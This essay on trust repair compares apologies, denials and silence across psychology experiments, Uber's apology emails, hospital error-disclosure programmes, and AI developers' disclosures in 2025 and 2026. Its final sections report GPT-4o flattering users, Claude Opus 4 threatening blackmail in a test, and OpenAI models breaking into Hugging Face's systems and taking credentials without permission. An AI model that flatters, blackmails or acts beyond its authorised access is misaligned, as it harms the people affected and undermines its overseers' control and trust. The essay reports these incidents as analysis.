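A developer that has to answer for a failure can admit it, deny it or refuse to comment. Psychology experiments on trust repair, meaning efforts to win back trust after a breach, suggest that an admission helps when people blame the failure on a lack of skill. When people suspect dishonesty, a denial often works better, sometimes even when there is strong evidence against the speaker, but it loses this advantage once the speaker is proven guilty.

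### The accountant and the tax return

Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether apologies or denials repair more trust. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) suspected in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* that the answer depended on the kind of breach. People attribute a competence violation to a lack of skill or knowledge, and an integrity violation to dishonesty or disregard of accepted principles.

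In their first study, 200 students, most of them taking graduate business courses, played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a video of a job interview. The recruiter said that people at the candidate's old firm had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and others that she was accused of doing it on purpose. The recruiter had no proof either way. In some versions, the candidate then took responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again; in others, she denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

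The students rated her competence and integrity from 1 to 7. They also said how likely they were to hire her, how much responsibility they would give her and how willing they were to risk depending on her. A separate group of 71 students rated her just before and just after the accusation, which shows how much damage the accusation did before she answered it.

| Average rating out of 7 | Before the accusation | After the accusation | After an apology | After a denial |
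|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accused of ignorance: her integrity | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Accused of ignorance: chance of hiring her | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Accused of cheating: her integrity | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Accused of cheating: chance of hiring her | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

An apology fully restored the rating of her integrity when she was accused of ignorance, but barely raised it when she was accused of cheating. Denying the cheating recovered about three quarters of the loss.

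Students rated her competence at 4.56 after she apologized for not knowing the tax rules and 4.46 after a denial, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They thought she was more honest after apologizing, and Kim and colleagues found that this explained the apology's effect on hiring. The doubtful listener in the earlier arithmetic relied on a developer more for the same reason.

### Why cheating once counts for more than failing once

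Kim and colleagues explain the difference with a theory that the psychologists Reeder and Brewer published in 1979. People assume that a skilled person can sometimes fail but that an unskilled person cannot perform brilliantly, so they treat one success as proof of skill and forgive the odd failure. For example, they still consider a baseball player a home run hitter if he hits one home run and then strikes out. They reason the opposite way about honesty. They think an honest person would never cheat, so they treat one dishonest act as proof of dishonesty. Good behaviour proves little to them, because a dishonest person may also behave well when someone is watching or there is nothing to gain by cheating. They therefore still see someone who embezzled once as an embezzler after years of good behaviour.

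A person who apologizes admits fault and promises not to repeat it. When the fault was a lack of skill, the admission does little damage to trust, and the promise helps repair it. But someone who admits to dishonesty confirms that they are dishonest, so people have little reason to believe the promise.

Bayes' rule gives a similar answer. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is honest. She expects an honest developer to knowingly sell a product with a serious hidden fault 2% of the time, and a dishonest one 40% of the time. As before, she expects an honest developer to admit a fault 90% of the time and a dishonest one 10% of the time. The developer then admits that it knew about the fault and sold the product anyway. Her belief in its honesty falls to 31%:

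(0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1) = 31%

The confession is still evidence of honesty, but the fault it reveals is stronger evidence against the developer. If the developer says nothing or denies the fault, and someone else proves it, the listener's belief falls to less than 1%. On these invented numbers, a careful listener should distrust both developers, but should think far worse of the one that hid the fault.

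### When the truth comes out

The second study tested whether people do think worse of the liar. It presented the same interviews to 444 students, who then read a ruling from the state board of accountancy that either cleared the candidate or found her guilty.

| Average rating out of 7 after the board found her guilty | She had apologised | She had denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: her integrity | 4.60 | 2.62 |
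| Ignorance: chance of hiring her | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Cheating: her integrity | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Cheating: chance of hiring her | 4.07 | 2.82 |

When guilt was proven, the earlier hiring result reversed, and students were more willing to hire a cheat who had confessed than one who had lied about it. Yet they rated the two almost equally on integrity and were no more willing to depend on the one who had confessed. Kim and colleagues call this a tendency to "irrationally reward" false denials, and suggest that managers should deliberately place more trust in people who have been honest.

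In the two studies, denying cheating rather than apologising for it raised an accountant's hiring rating by 0.88 points if nobody learned the truth, and lowered it by 1.25 points if the truth came out. A guilty accountant who cared only about getting the job would therefore do better to lie if the chance of exposure was below about 41% (0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 1.25)). If she cared only about seeming honest, she would do better to lie at almost any chance of exposure. When the fault was ignorance, apologising was the better choice whether or not the truth came out. This calculation combines two groups of students and ignores other penalties for lying, such as losing a licence, so the exact threshold means little. But it shows that the students' ratings gave a guilty person a reason to admit mistakes and to lie about cheating.

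When the board cleared her of cheating, students rated her integrity lower if she had apologised (3.39) than if she had denied it (5.30). A developer that apologises for a failure before it knows the cause could lose trust in the same way if the failure turns out to be somebody else's fault.

### Refusing to comment

Companies under suspicion often neither admit nor deny anything. The same four researchers tested this response in *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007). They repeated the accountant's interview with 102 American graduate students and added a version in which she declined to confirm or deny the accusation, saying the details should stay between her and her old firm.

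Another 241 students in Singapore saw news reports about a fictional chief executive. He had persuaded his employees to accept a 10% pay cut by promising to give up some of his shares, but anonymous sources later said he had received the shares anyway. The two versions of the reports differed on whether he had known, when he made the promise, that the company could not take the shares back.

| Average rating of integrity out of 7 | Apology | Denial | No comment |
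|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, ignorance | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| Chief executive, ignorance | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| Accountant, dishonesty | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Chief executive, dishonesty | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |

Refusing to comment was never the most effective response. Ferrin and colleagues explain this with an idea from the philosopher Spinoza, which later experiments support: people believe a statement as they take it in, and reject it afterwards only if they have the time and motivation. So people start out believing an accusation. A denial gives them a reason to reject it, and an apology gives them a reason to expect better in future, but a refusal to comment gives them neither. Many students in Singapore thought that the executive's refusal was legitimate and still held it against him.

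This seems to contradict the results of the disclosure game run by Jin and colleagues, in which many players trusted silence too much. But in that game nobody had accused the silent player of anything. Silence may protect a developer only until a journalist names a particular fault.

Even so, the accountant accused of cheating seemed more honest when she refused to comment than when she confessed. Ferrin and colleagues note that lawyers often advise clients to stay silent, which may help win the case but damage the client's reputation. Hospitals have tried to reduce this conflict with apology laws and disclosure programmes. These results suggest that silence may also protect the reputation of a client who is guilty of dishonesty.

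### Companies and bribes

People might judge a company more harshly than a job applicant, because they expect companies to lie. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, gave 282 students in Sweden newspaper articles about Renergi, an invented energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials on its instructions. Some students read that the investigation was still under way and that the officials denied taking money. Others saw a still from a hidden-camera video of an official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. In a second article, Renergi either admitted the bribery and apologised or called the allegations groundless.

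Students rated Renergi's integrity higher after a denial than after an apology, both when the evidence was weak (3.59 versus 2.44 out of 7) and when they saw the video (3.16 versus 2.43). The researchers had expected the denial to backfire when the evidence was strong. The video did remove most of the denial's advantage in students' willingness to rely on the company, which was 2.61 after a denial and 2.46 after an apology, a difference that may be due to chance.

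Fuoli and colleagues offer several reasons why the denial still worked despite the video. The students rated the strength of the evidence at 4.84 out of 7 on average, so many still had doubts. Sweden also has little corruption, which may have made the accusation harder to believe. The experiment measured only first reactions, so it cannot show what would have happened after months of investigation.

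Another experiment, with 368 people, compared an organisation's apology for an ethical failure with an excuse and with a refusal to accept the accusation. People believed the apology more than the other responses, which raised their trust, but it also made the organisation seem more responsible, which lowered it. If so, apologising should do less damage to trust the stronger the evidence of fault, because an audience that is already sure who was responsible learns nothing new from the apology.

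People can reasonably think better of Renergi after a denial than after an apology, because an apology removes all doubt about its guilt, while a denial leaves some chance that it is innocent. But a guilty company can issue the same denial as an innocent one. Trust that rests on a denial therefore fails Jacovi and Miller's test, because a reader who believes the denial would trust the guilty company as much as the innocent one. A false denial may be the most effective way to restore trust after dishonesty, at least until somebody proves it false, so a company's success in regaining trust is not evidence that it deserves that trust.

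### Apologies to 1.5 million Uber passengers

These students risked nothing by trusting the wrong accountant. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) measured real customers' spending. Their experiment covered 1.5 million Uber passengers in six large American markets who had arrived much later than the app predicted, usually by at least 10 to 15 minutes. A comparison with similar passengers who had arrived on time suggested that a trip this late reduced a customer's later spending by 5% to 10%.

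An hour after the late trip, Uber emailed some of the passengers. One version of the email contained a basic apology, another admitted that "our estimate was off", and a third said that Uber was working hard to provide arrival times passengers could count on. Half of all the passengers received a $5 coupon, whether or not they got an apology.

An apology without a coupon had no reliable effect on spending in the following week, and its effect became slightly negative over three months. A basic apology with a coupon raised spending by about 1.5% in the first week, after subtracting the coupon's value. A coupon alone raised it by the same amount, so the apology seems to have added little at first. Passengers who were promised better estimates but given no coupon spent about 1.6% less over eight weeks than those who heard nothing, although this figure is imprecise.

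A late trip looks like a failure of competence, the kind of failure for which the accountant's apology worked best. But her apology was tested against a denial, while Uber's was tested against silence about a delay that nobody had publicly accused the company of causing, so the two results can both hold if an apology works better than a denial but no better than saying nothing.

Halperin and colleagues had predicted that words alone would do little to repair trust. If apologising requires no sacrifice, good and bad companies will both do it, so customers can't use an apology to tell them apart. An apology is informative only if it comes with a sacrifice that a company expecting to lose its customers anyway would not want to make. An AI developer can make this kind of sacrifice by compensating the people it harmed or withdrawing a profitable product.

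They also predicted that an apology would help least after a moderately late trip. Even a good company is sometimes slightly late, and a storm or a traffic jam may cause an extreme delay. A moderate delay is the clearest sign of a bad company, so customers are less unsure about the company, and an apology can do less to change their minds. Customers' spending roughly followed this pattern.

Three of the four researchers worked for Uber during the project, though no one at the company had the right to review their paper before publication. A more serious limit is that the failure was small, since arriving 15 minutes late does much less harm than receiving the wrong dose of a drug.

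### When failures repeat

Uber sent another apology to a random selection of passengers who had a second or third late trip. The first apology with a coupon had raised spending by about 2% in the short term. The second had no clear effect, and the third reduced spending, even though it came with another $5. Halperin and colleagues suggest that customers hear an apology as a promise to do better. If the company fails again, it has broken that promise, and customers who doubted its skill start to doubt its honesty.

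Research on robots has found a similar limit. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 240 people worked with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes. After each mistake it offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise, but none of these fully restored trust after three mistakes. In a University of Michigan summary of the study, Connor Esterwood advised making sure a robot has mastered a task before it tries to win back trust, because otherwise the loss may be permanent. For a developer, that would mean fixing a fault, or saying that it has not yet been fixed, before promising that it will not return.

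The robot in that study may have failed too often for trust to recover between failures. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, allowed more time for recovery. They had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner that at one point refused to help. It told half of the players only that it was busy, and the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. Trust fell sharply in both groups, from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5. By the end of the game it had recovered to 7.89 among players who heard the explanation, but only to 6.21 among the rest. The groups were small and the robot had a good excuse. Still, a researcher who measured trust only right after the refusal would have concluded that explaining didn't help. Most experiments on apologies measure trust only once, soon after the apology.

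Experiments have produced mixed results on whether a robot's apology repairs trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three experiments in which it did and three in which it did not. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, also found mixed results in research on AI systems that apologise to their users. Either way, these studies are poor evidence about apologies from developers, because a chatbot can apologise thousands of times a day at almost no cost, without anyone at the company accepting responsibility or even knowing that something went wrong.

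### Confessing before somebody else tells

Trial lawyers have long advised revealing damaging facts about a client before the other side can. Psychologists call this stealing thunder. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle tested it in 1993 with a mock trial, in which either the defence or the prosecution revealed incriminating evidence about the defendant. When the defence revealed it first, jurors found the defendant more credible and were less likely to vote guilty. Later studies have found similar benefits for companies and politicians. Stealing thunder does not require an apology or any expression of remorse.

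What the speaker says about the confession also matters. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, tested this with an invented wrongdoer called Brian. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students learned that Brian was a politician whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. The news came from either an oversight committee or Brian himself. In some versions, Brian also explained why he was confessing (he did not want to break the public's trust) or how he had found the problem (his team had investigated extensively).

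Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues pooled this experiment with five similar ones and found that both explanations made Brian seem more trustworthy and credible than a confession alone, but no more expert. They consider this useful for people who must confess before they know all the facts. A dishonest developer could also use it by adding a sentence about its respect for the public's trust to any confession. A description of how the developer found the fault is harder to invent, because outsiders can ask about the people and tests it mentions.

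The benefit varies with the audience. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that when a company revealed bad news about itself, a tactic called stealing thunder, consumers reacted considerably less harshly, unless the company had a good reputation, in which case it made no difference. Here too, candour helped most when people already doubted the speaker. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), stealing thunder worked when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. People are more likely to notice this with AI developers, because critics already describe their admissions as marketing. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises and concluded that the tactic may not work in the same way, or as strongly, across cultures.

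The stealing-thunder experiments compare confessing a fault with having somebody else expose it, not with keeping it secret. They give a developer good reason to speak first if it expects a leak, but little reason to reveal a fault that only its own staff could discover. The advantage of confessing first also disappears once a victim has spoken, as Hugging Face had before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July 2026 attack.

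### What kind of failure is an AI failure?

Students were told that the accountant had filed a wrong tax return either out of ignorance or to cheat, but the return was equally wrong in both cases. Kim and colleagues point out that many real breaches of trust are open to both interpretations, and that the one people choose can decide whether they ever trust the person again. AI failures are often open to both interpretations too.

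Suppose the hospital in the earlier example discovers the ten wrong doses a week on its own. If the developer never tested its model on handwriting, the hospital will probably see a lack of skill, and an apology should help. If the developer measured the 5% error rate before the sale and kept quiet, the hospital will see dishonesty, and an apology may do little good. Patients get the same wrong doses in both cases, so the hospital's reaction depends on what the developer knew and when, and the developer holds most of the evidence about that.

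A developer therefore has an incentive to describe every failure as a lack of skill and then apologise for it. Saying "our model misbehaved" suggests that the fault was a technical surprise. That statement may be accurate and still omit the more damaging fact that the developer knew about the problem and released the model anyway. Customers can ask when anyone at the company first saw signs of the fault, and who decided to go ahead with the release.

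A model's own behaviour can also make it harder to tell whether a failure reflects on the developer's skill or its honesty. Claude's blackmail threat in Anthropic's test looked malicious, but it may be better evidence of how well Anthropic trains models than of how honest the company is. People who read about a model lying or scheming could easily come to distrust the company's integrity, though none of these experiments tested whether they do.

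A developer's earlier admissions can also change how people classify a later failure. A company that has said publicly that it does not understand its models cannot easily claim that a strange failure was a surprise. Some customers will remember the warning and blame the company less, as people who had seen a range did in Batteux's vaccine experiment. Others will conclude that the company knew it could not predict the product and sold it anyway, which is close to an integrity violation. Which view is more reasonable depends on what the company did about its ignorance before the failure, such as whether it tested the product more thoroughly or kept it out of hospitals.

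## What medicine learned from disclosing errors

Most laboratory experiments on apology ask people to judge strangers who have done them no harm, whereas hospitals must deal with people they have injured. Since 2001, some American hospitals have admitted their errors to injured patients and offered them money, and researchers have counted the lawsuits that followed. These programmes do not seem to have raised the hospitals' costs. Laws that only make it safer for doctors to say sorry have had worse results.

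### From "deny and defend" to disclosure

Critics call the traditional response to an injured patient "deny and defend". The hospital says little, waits for a claim and hands it to lawyers. As McMichael (2019) explains in *The Failure of "Sorry"*, lawyers told doctors not to apologise because a court could treat the apology as evidence of fault. Many patients therefore never learned that anyone had made a mistake.

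The University of Michigan Health System worked in this way until 2001. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) describes how that changed. In July 2001 the health system began admitting fault and offering compensation whenever its own investigation found an error. In April 2002 it started passing what the investigators learned to the staff who review doctors' work and improve care, and by February 2003 the programme was fully running.

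A case now starts when an employee, a patient, a relative or a lawyer reports an injury. A risk manager with clinical experience investigates and talks to the patient as the facts emerge. If the hospital finds that it made an error, it says so and offers compensation. If it finds no error, it explains why and fights any claim.

| University of Michigan | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
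| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |
| Average compensation to patients, per $1,000 of revenue | $16.64 | $6.90 | −59% |
| Average legal costs, per $1,000 of revenue | $2.26 | $0.88 | −61% |

The fall in claims is more impressive than it looks, because the count includes claims that the hospital started by telling a patient about an error. Nearly all of the clear improvement was a drop in lawsuits. Claims that never reached court also fell, but by an amount that could be due to chance.

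Kachalia and Kaufman's team compared the hospital only with its own past, so they cannot say how much of the change the programme caused. Michigan had passed a law in 1994 that capped some damages and made patients give six months' notice before suing, and claims fell across the state during the later years of the study. But the hospital's claim rate was steady until July 2001 and started falling then, and its costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below what its actuaries had predicted from earlier experience. The programme therefore probably helped, but it combined disclosure with compensation and safety work, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

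A later study of the same programme looked only at digestive medicine. Medical Economics' *Medical error disclosure program cuts costs, claims* reports that claims fell from 38 to 28 even though the later period had far more patient visits. The rate fell from about 16 to 7 claims per 100,000 visits. The study covered just 66 claims and again had no comparison hospital, so it adds only a little to the evidence.

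### When an honest hospital says it did nothing wrong

Kachalia and colleagues suggest that patients and their lawyers may have believed the hospital when it denied making an error because they knew it admitted errors at other times. This possible explanation matters for any organisation deciding whether to be candid.

Suppose mistakes cause half of the injuries that patients complain about. If a hospital denies every mistake, its denial tells the patient nothing, and the chance that there was a mistake stays at 50%. If another hospital admits 90% of its mistakes, a denial from that hospital lowers the chance to 9%:

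(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%

The second patient has much less reason to hire a lawyer. In the experiments on trust repair, a guilty company could gain as much from a denial as an innocent one. Here the hospital's denial is credible only because the hospital has a record of admitting fault, and patients would have reason to stop believing its denials if that record got worse.

But patients have to take much of this on trust, because the hospital decides what counts as an error. It paid about 53 claims a year before the programme and 32 a year afterwards, and the share of settled claims that ended in a payment fell from 50.5% to 42.8%. Relative to revenue, almost nine tenths of the saving came from paying patients less, and the rest from lower legal costs. Kachalia and colleagues could not tell whether payments fell because the hospital injured fewer people, because some patients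 wanted only an explanation, or because the hospital failed to disclose some of its errors.

### The Massachusetts hospitals

Six hospitals in Massachusetts tried a similar programme, called Communication, Apology and Resolution. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) found that 91% of the events it handled did not qualify for compensation. Most of the work was therefore explaining what had happened. Only 5% of events led to a claim or lawsuit.

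When the hospitals did pay, the median payment was $75,000. Stanford Medicine's *In patient injury cases, offering apology does not lead to lawsuit increase* (2017) compares this with a national median of about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice lawsuits in 2015. The comparison probably makes the programme look better than it is, because people who sue and win are likely to have worse injuries than the average person who accepts an offer.

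A year later, Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) ran a fairer test in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, comparing trends at four of the hospitals with trends at similar hospitals that had no programme. Some of the four did better on new claims and legal defence costs. Other outcomes did not clearly change, and none of the hospitals got worse. The four hospitals did not repeat Michigan's steep fall in costs, which suggests that something besides disclosure contributed to it.

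Even this modest result is disputed. In *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program*, LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023) alleged three serious flaws in the statistics. Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia and colleagues (2023) answered in their *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz* that the critics' method was wrong for the question and produced inaccurate results. In *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023), the critics welcomed the original researchers' concession that they had not meant to show cause and effect. *Recognition of medical error* (2025), a review of open disclosure, still predicts significant savings from it. The Massachusetts comparison supports the weaker claim that hospitals can disclose errors and pay for them without obvious financial harm.

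Lawsuits and costs are also indirect measures of trust, and they are weak evidence of whether patients are safer. According to Fierce Healthcare's report on the Massachusetts study, experts want more research before they accept that these programmes improve safety.

### Why protecting the word "sorry" was not enough

Thirty-nine states passed apology laws, which stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Most are "partial" laws, which cover expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. Virginia's law, for example, protects condolences but explicitly excludes "a statement of fault". A few states, including Colorado and Georgia, protect both.

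*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested the effects of these laws using eight years of records from a large malpractice insurer, covering about 90% of American doctors in one specialty. The laws made no substantial difference for doctors who performed surgery. According to a Newswise summary of the study, those who did not perform surgery faced about as many claims as before, but the claims were 46% more likely to become lawsuits, and payments more than doubled.

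The researchers think the difference lies in what patients already know. A patient who learns that a sponge was left inside her body knows that her surgeon made a mistake, but a patient whose illness gets worse usually can't tell whether her doctor missed a symptom or she was unlucky until the doctor apologises. She can't use the apology in court, but she can now look for evidence that is admissible.

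*Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review, describes a more favourable study, in which the economists Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found that payments were $32,342 (13%) lower in states with apology laws. McMichael reports that Ho and Liu also found that the number of paid claims rose by about 15% after a law passed, though they concluded that in the long run the laws had no effect on that number or reduced it. Their data left out claims that ended without a payment, which are more than half of all claims. The insurer's data included those claims but covered only one specialty. Neither team could see whether doctors apologised more often. So the laws have not reliably reduced lawsuits or payments, and for some doctors they may have increased both.

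McMichael attributes the better results of hospital programmes to the training and support they give doctors. He also draws on work by the legal scholar Erin O'Hara O'Connor, who found that an effective apology identifies the wrongful act, expresses remorse, promises not to repeat it and offers to repair the damage. A patient in Michigan whose doctor made an error can get all four, while a partial apology law protects only the expression of remorse.

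Doctors may not know what they can safely say. In one Ohio case, a surgeon told a dead patient's family that he had nicked an artery and took full responsibility. An appeals court ruled that the state's apology law did not cover his admission, though the Ohio Supreme Court later took a broader view of the law in a different case. A cautious doctor will say she is sorry but leave out the cause. The patient then knows there was a problem but not what caused it, and a lawsuit may be the best way to find out. In a survey that McMichael cites of families who had sued, 24% said they did so when they realised that their doctors had not been completely honest, and the same share said they needed the money.

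More lawsuits are a failure by the legislators' own standard, but they may not be bad for patients. A patient who learns from an apology that her doctor harmed her, and then wins compensation, had trusted that doctor too much. Uber's apologies without a coupon also failed to win customers back, but its passengers already knew they had arrived late.

### What patients think of a doctor who admits an error

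Lawsuit figures cannot show whether disclosure makes patients trust their doctors, but Mazor, Simon and colleagues (2004) asked about trust directly in *Health plan members' views about disclosure of medical errors*. They posted a questionnaire to 1,500 members of a New England health plan, and 66% replied. Each person read about a doctor who had failed either to check for a penicillin allergy or to monitor an epilepsy drug properly, with life-threatening or less serious results. The doctor then accepted responsibility and apologised, or expressed regret without doing either.

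People had more trust in the doctor who took responsibility, were more satisfied and were less likely to say they would change doctors. But they were less likely to seek legal advice in only one of the four combinations of error and outcome. People can trust a doctor's honesty and still want compensation. 83% of respondents thought patients should receive money if an error harmed them, but only 12.7% thought so if it did no harm.

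The less trusted doctor in the experiment expressed regret but accepted no responsibility, which is roughly the kind of statement a partial apology law protects. A law that encourages such statements could therefore easily disappoint the people who wrote it.

The experiment's questionnaire described the error to every reader. Mazor and colleagues therefore compared a frank doctor with an evasive one, and did not test what happens when a doctor hides an error and the patient never suspects it. Many studies of disclosure have the same limit. Almost everyone (98.8%) wanted doctors to tell them about errors, but a doctor who cares only about her reputation might still prefer to say nothing.

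### Doctors who say "I'm not sure"

Doctors disagree about whether to tell patients that they are unsure of a diagnosis. Some doctors in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (2024) thought openness built trust, but one saw no point in telling a patient that a clear CT scan might have missed something, because "that confidence goes on to your patients". A developer whose model passes a safety test faces much the same choice about whether to mention what the test could have missed.

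In *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Bhise, Meyer and colleagues (2018) asked 71 parents to read about a child with a stomach ache that had lasted three weeks. In one version, the doctor said they were "not sure" of the cause. In the others, the doctor named the most likely cause or listed several possible ones. Parents who read the "not sure" version thought the doctor was less competent, trusted the doctor less and were less inclined to follow the advice. The doctors in the other versions didn't know the cause either, but they gave parents useful information about what it might be. Each group had only about 24 parents, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

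*To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (Cox, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from Britain. The researchers showed 111 people two videos of the same consultation, about either headaches or a change in bowel habits. The doctor expressed a lot of uncertainty in one video and none in the other. The uncertain doctor worried people 1.14 points more on a ten-point scale, yet 64% preferred that video. Participants also rated the uncertain doctor slightly higher on trust and competence, but those differences could be due to chance.

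The British doctor mixed direct and indirect statements, which may have softened the effect of any single "I don't know". The viewers also saw both videos, while real patients usually hear only one version, so the confident doctor may have looked evasive by comparison.

Older research is just as divided. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 19 studies. In a British study, patients reacted worse to phrases such as "I don't know" than their doctors did, but did not mind when a doctor looked something up. In an American study of 43 patients, direct admissions of uncertainty were linked to greater satisfaction only if the doctor also gave more information and treated the patient as a partner. A much larger American study, with 4,746 patients, found no link between admitting uncertainty and lower ratings. *Humanization interventions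 in primary health care* (2026), a review of reviews, gives a total of 6,037 patients across the 19 studies, so most of them came from that one study.

There is better evidence about another kind of bad news, the prognosis of an advanced illness. *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* (2025) describes research in which patients preferred realistic information and it helped to build trust, although doctors had once feared that an honest prognosis would do harm. According to the article, researchers have paid much less attention to uncertain diagnoses. For now, the most useful lesson for AI developers is probably to follow "we don't know" with what they do know and what they will do to find out.

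### From hospitals to AI developers

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was unusually like a medical injury, because it had a victim who knew about it. Delangue asked for traces and computing power, which resembled the explanation and compensation that a Michigan patient gets after an error.

Most admissions by AI developers don't involve an injured person to compensate or a lawsuit to avoid. Neither existed, for example, when Anthropic reported that Claude had threatened blackmail in a test. Michigan saved money mainly on lawsuits, so a developer that nobody is about to sue cannot expect similar savings from admitting failures.

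Even when an AI model does hurt someone, the victim may not find out. In the hypothetical hospital that uses a model to summarise letters, a patient who gets the wrong dose might blame her illness or her nurse. Like patients of doctors who do not operate, she might first learn of the error from an apology. The developer may not know her name either, since its customer is the hospital. Admitting the fault could lead to claims that nobody would otherwise have made, so candour may cost a developer more than it cost Michigan. That would give the developer a stronger motive to keep quiet, and so give its customers more reason to want the truth.

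Hospitals also answer to outsiders. Doctors have a professional duty to their patients and can lose their licences. Insurers examine claims, and a patient who doubts the hospital's account can ask a court to order it to produce its records. These checks are part of why a hospital's denial is credible. An AI developer usually investigates itself, and few outsiders can force it to release its findings, although incident-reporting laws could reduce this difference. When a developer says it investigated a complaint and found no fault, the public has less reason to believe it than a Michigan patient has to believe the hospital.

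Developers could still copy Michigan's practice of investigating before accepting blame, which avoids apologising for somebody else's mistake. Michigan also normally settles in the hospital's name, so individual doctors have less to fear from admitting a mistake.

Michigan's staff remained willing to report errors after the hospital started telling patients about them. They and others reported 2,660 incidents to its risk managers in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008, counting near misses and general concerns as well as injuries. Lawsuits against the hospital fell by about two thirds, even though the raw count of incidents makes it look more dangerous, as it does for the developer that found 40 failures because it made 10,000 attempts.

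## How AI developers disclosed failures in 2025 and 2026

AI developers have published several detailed accounts of their failures since the spring of 2025, but their first accounts were rarely complete. In two cases, OpenAI's first account left out warnings from its staff that became public later.

### Flattery and blackmail in 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025), the company explained that it had relied too much on short-term user feedback.

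OpenAI went further on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in a trial liked it, which it now said was "the wrong call". It promised that such doubts could block future launches even if the measurements looked good. This account was more useful to customers because it revealed that OpenAI had received a warning and overridden it.

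Later that month, Anthropic disclosed misbehaviour that nobody outside the company was complaining about. The 120-page system card it released with Claude Opus 4 described the test in which the model threatened blackmail. Goldman (2025) reported the reaction in the Fortune article *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*. People she knew called the results "scary" and "crazy", and some critics on social media said the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic. The company had released the model with stricter safeguards than any earlier one, but this did not reassure everybody.

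Goldman praised Anthropic's openness but thought the backlash could lead other companies to disclose less. She pointed out that Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 with no system card. Both releases came before the backlash, so it cannot have caused them. The backlash also didn't stop Anthropic from later publishing its doubts about Claude Sonnet 4.5's good result on the same test.

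### Hugging Face spoke first

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, though the company did not know whose system it was. It described the weaknesses that had let the intruder in and said it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it apologised to users for any disruption.

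OpenAI was one of those customers. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in a test environment, where they found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the models had collected. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its staff warned Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, so both companies were investigating the same incident.

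OpenAI announced its role in the break-in on 21 July, one day after making the connection and eight days after the break-in ended. An OpenAI team had first seen a model reach the internet without permission about eight weeks before the announcement.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thought OpenAI deserved "nonzero credit" for disclosing the hack quickly once it knew. He also noted that Hugging Face had already gone to the authorities. Its investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. A dishonest company in that position would probably have confessed too, so the quick admission is only weak evidence of honesty.

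### What OpenAI said on 21 July

OpenAI (2026) titled its announcement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The title did not make clear that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI disclosed this in the text. It attributed the attack to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and "an even more capable pre-release model". It called the incident unprecedented and its findings preliminary.

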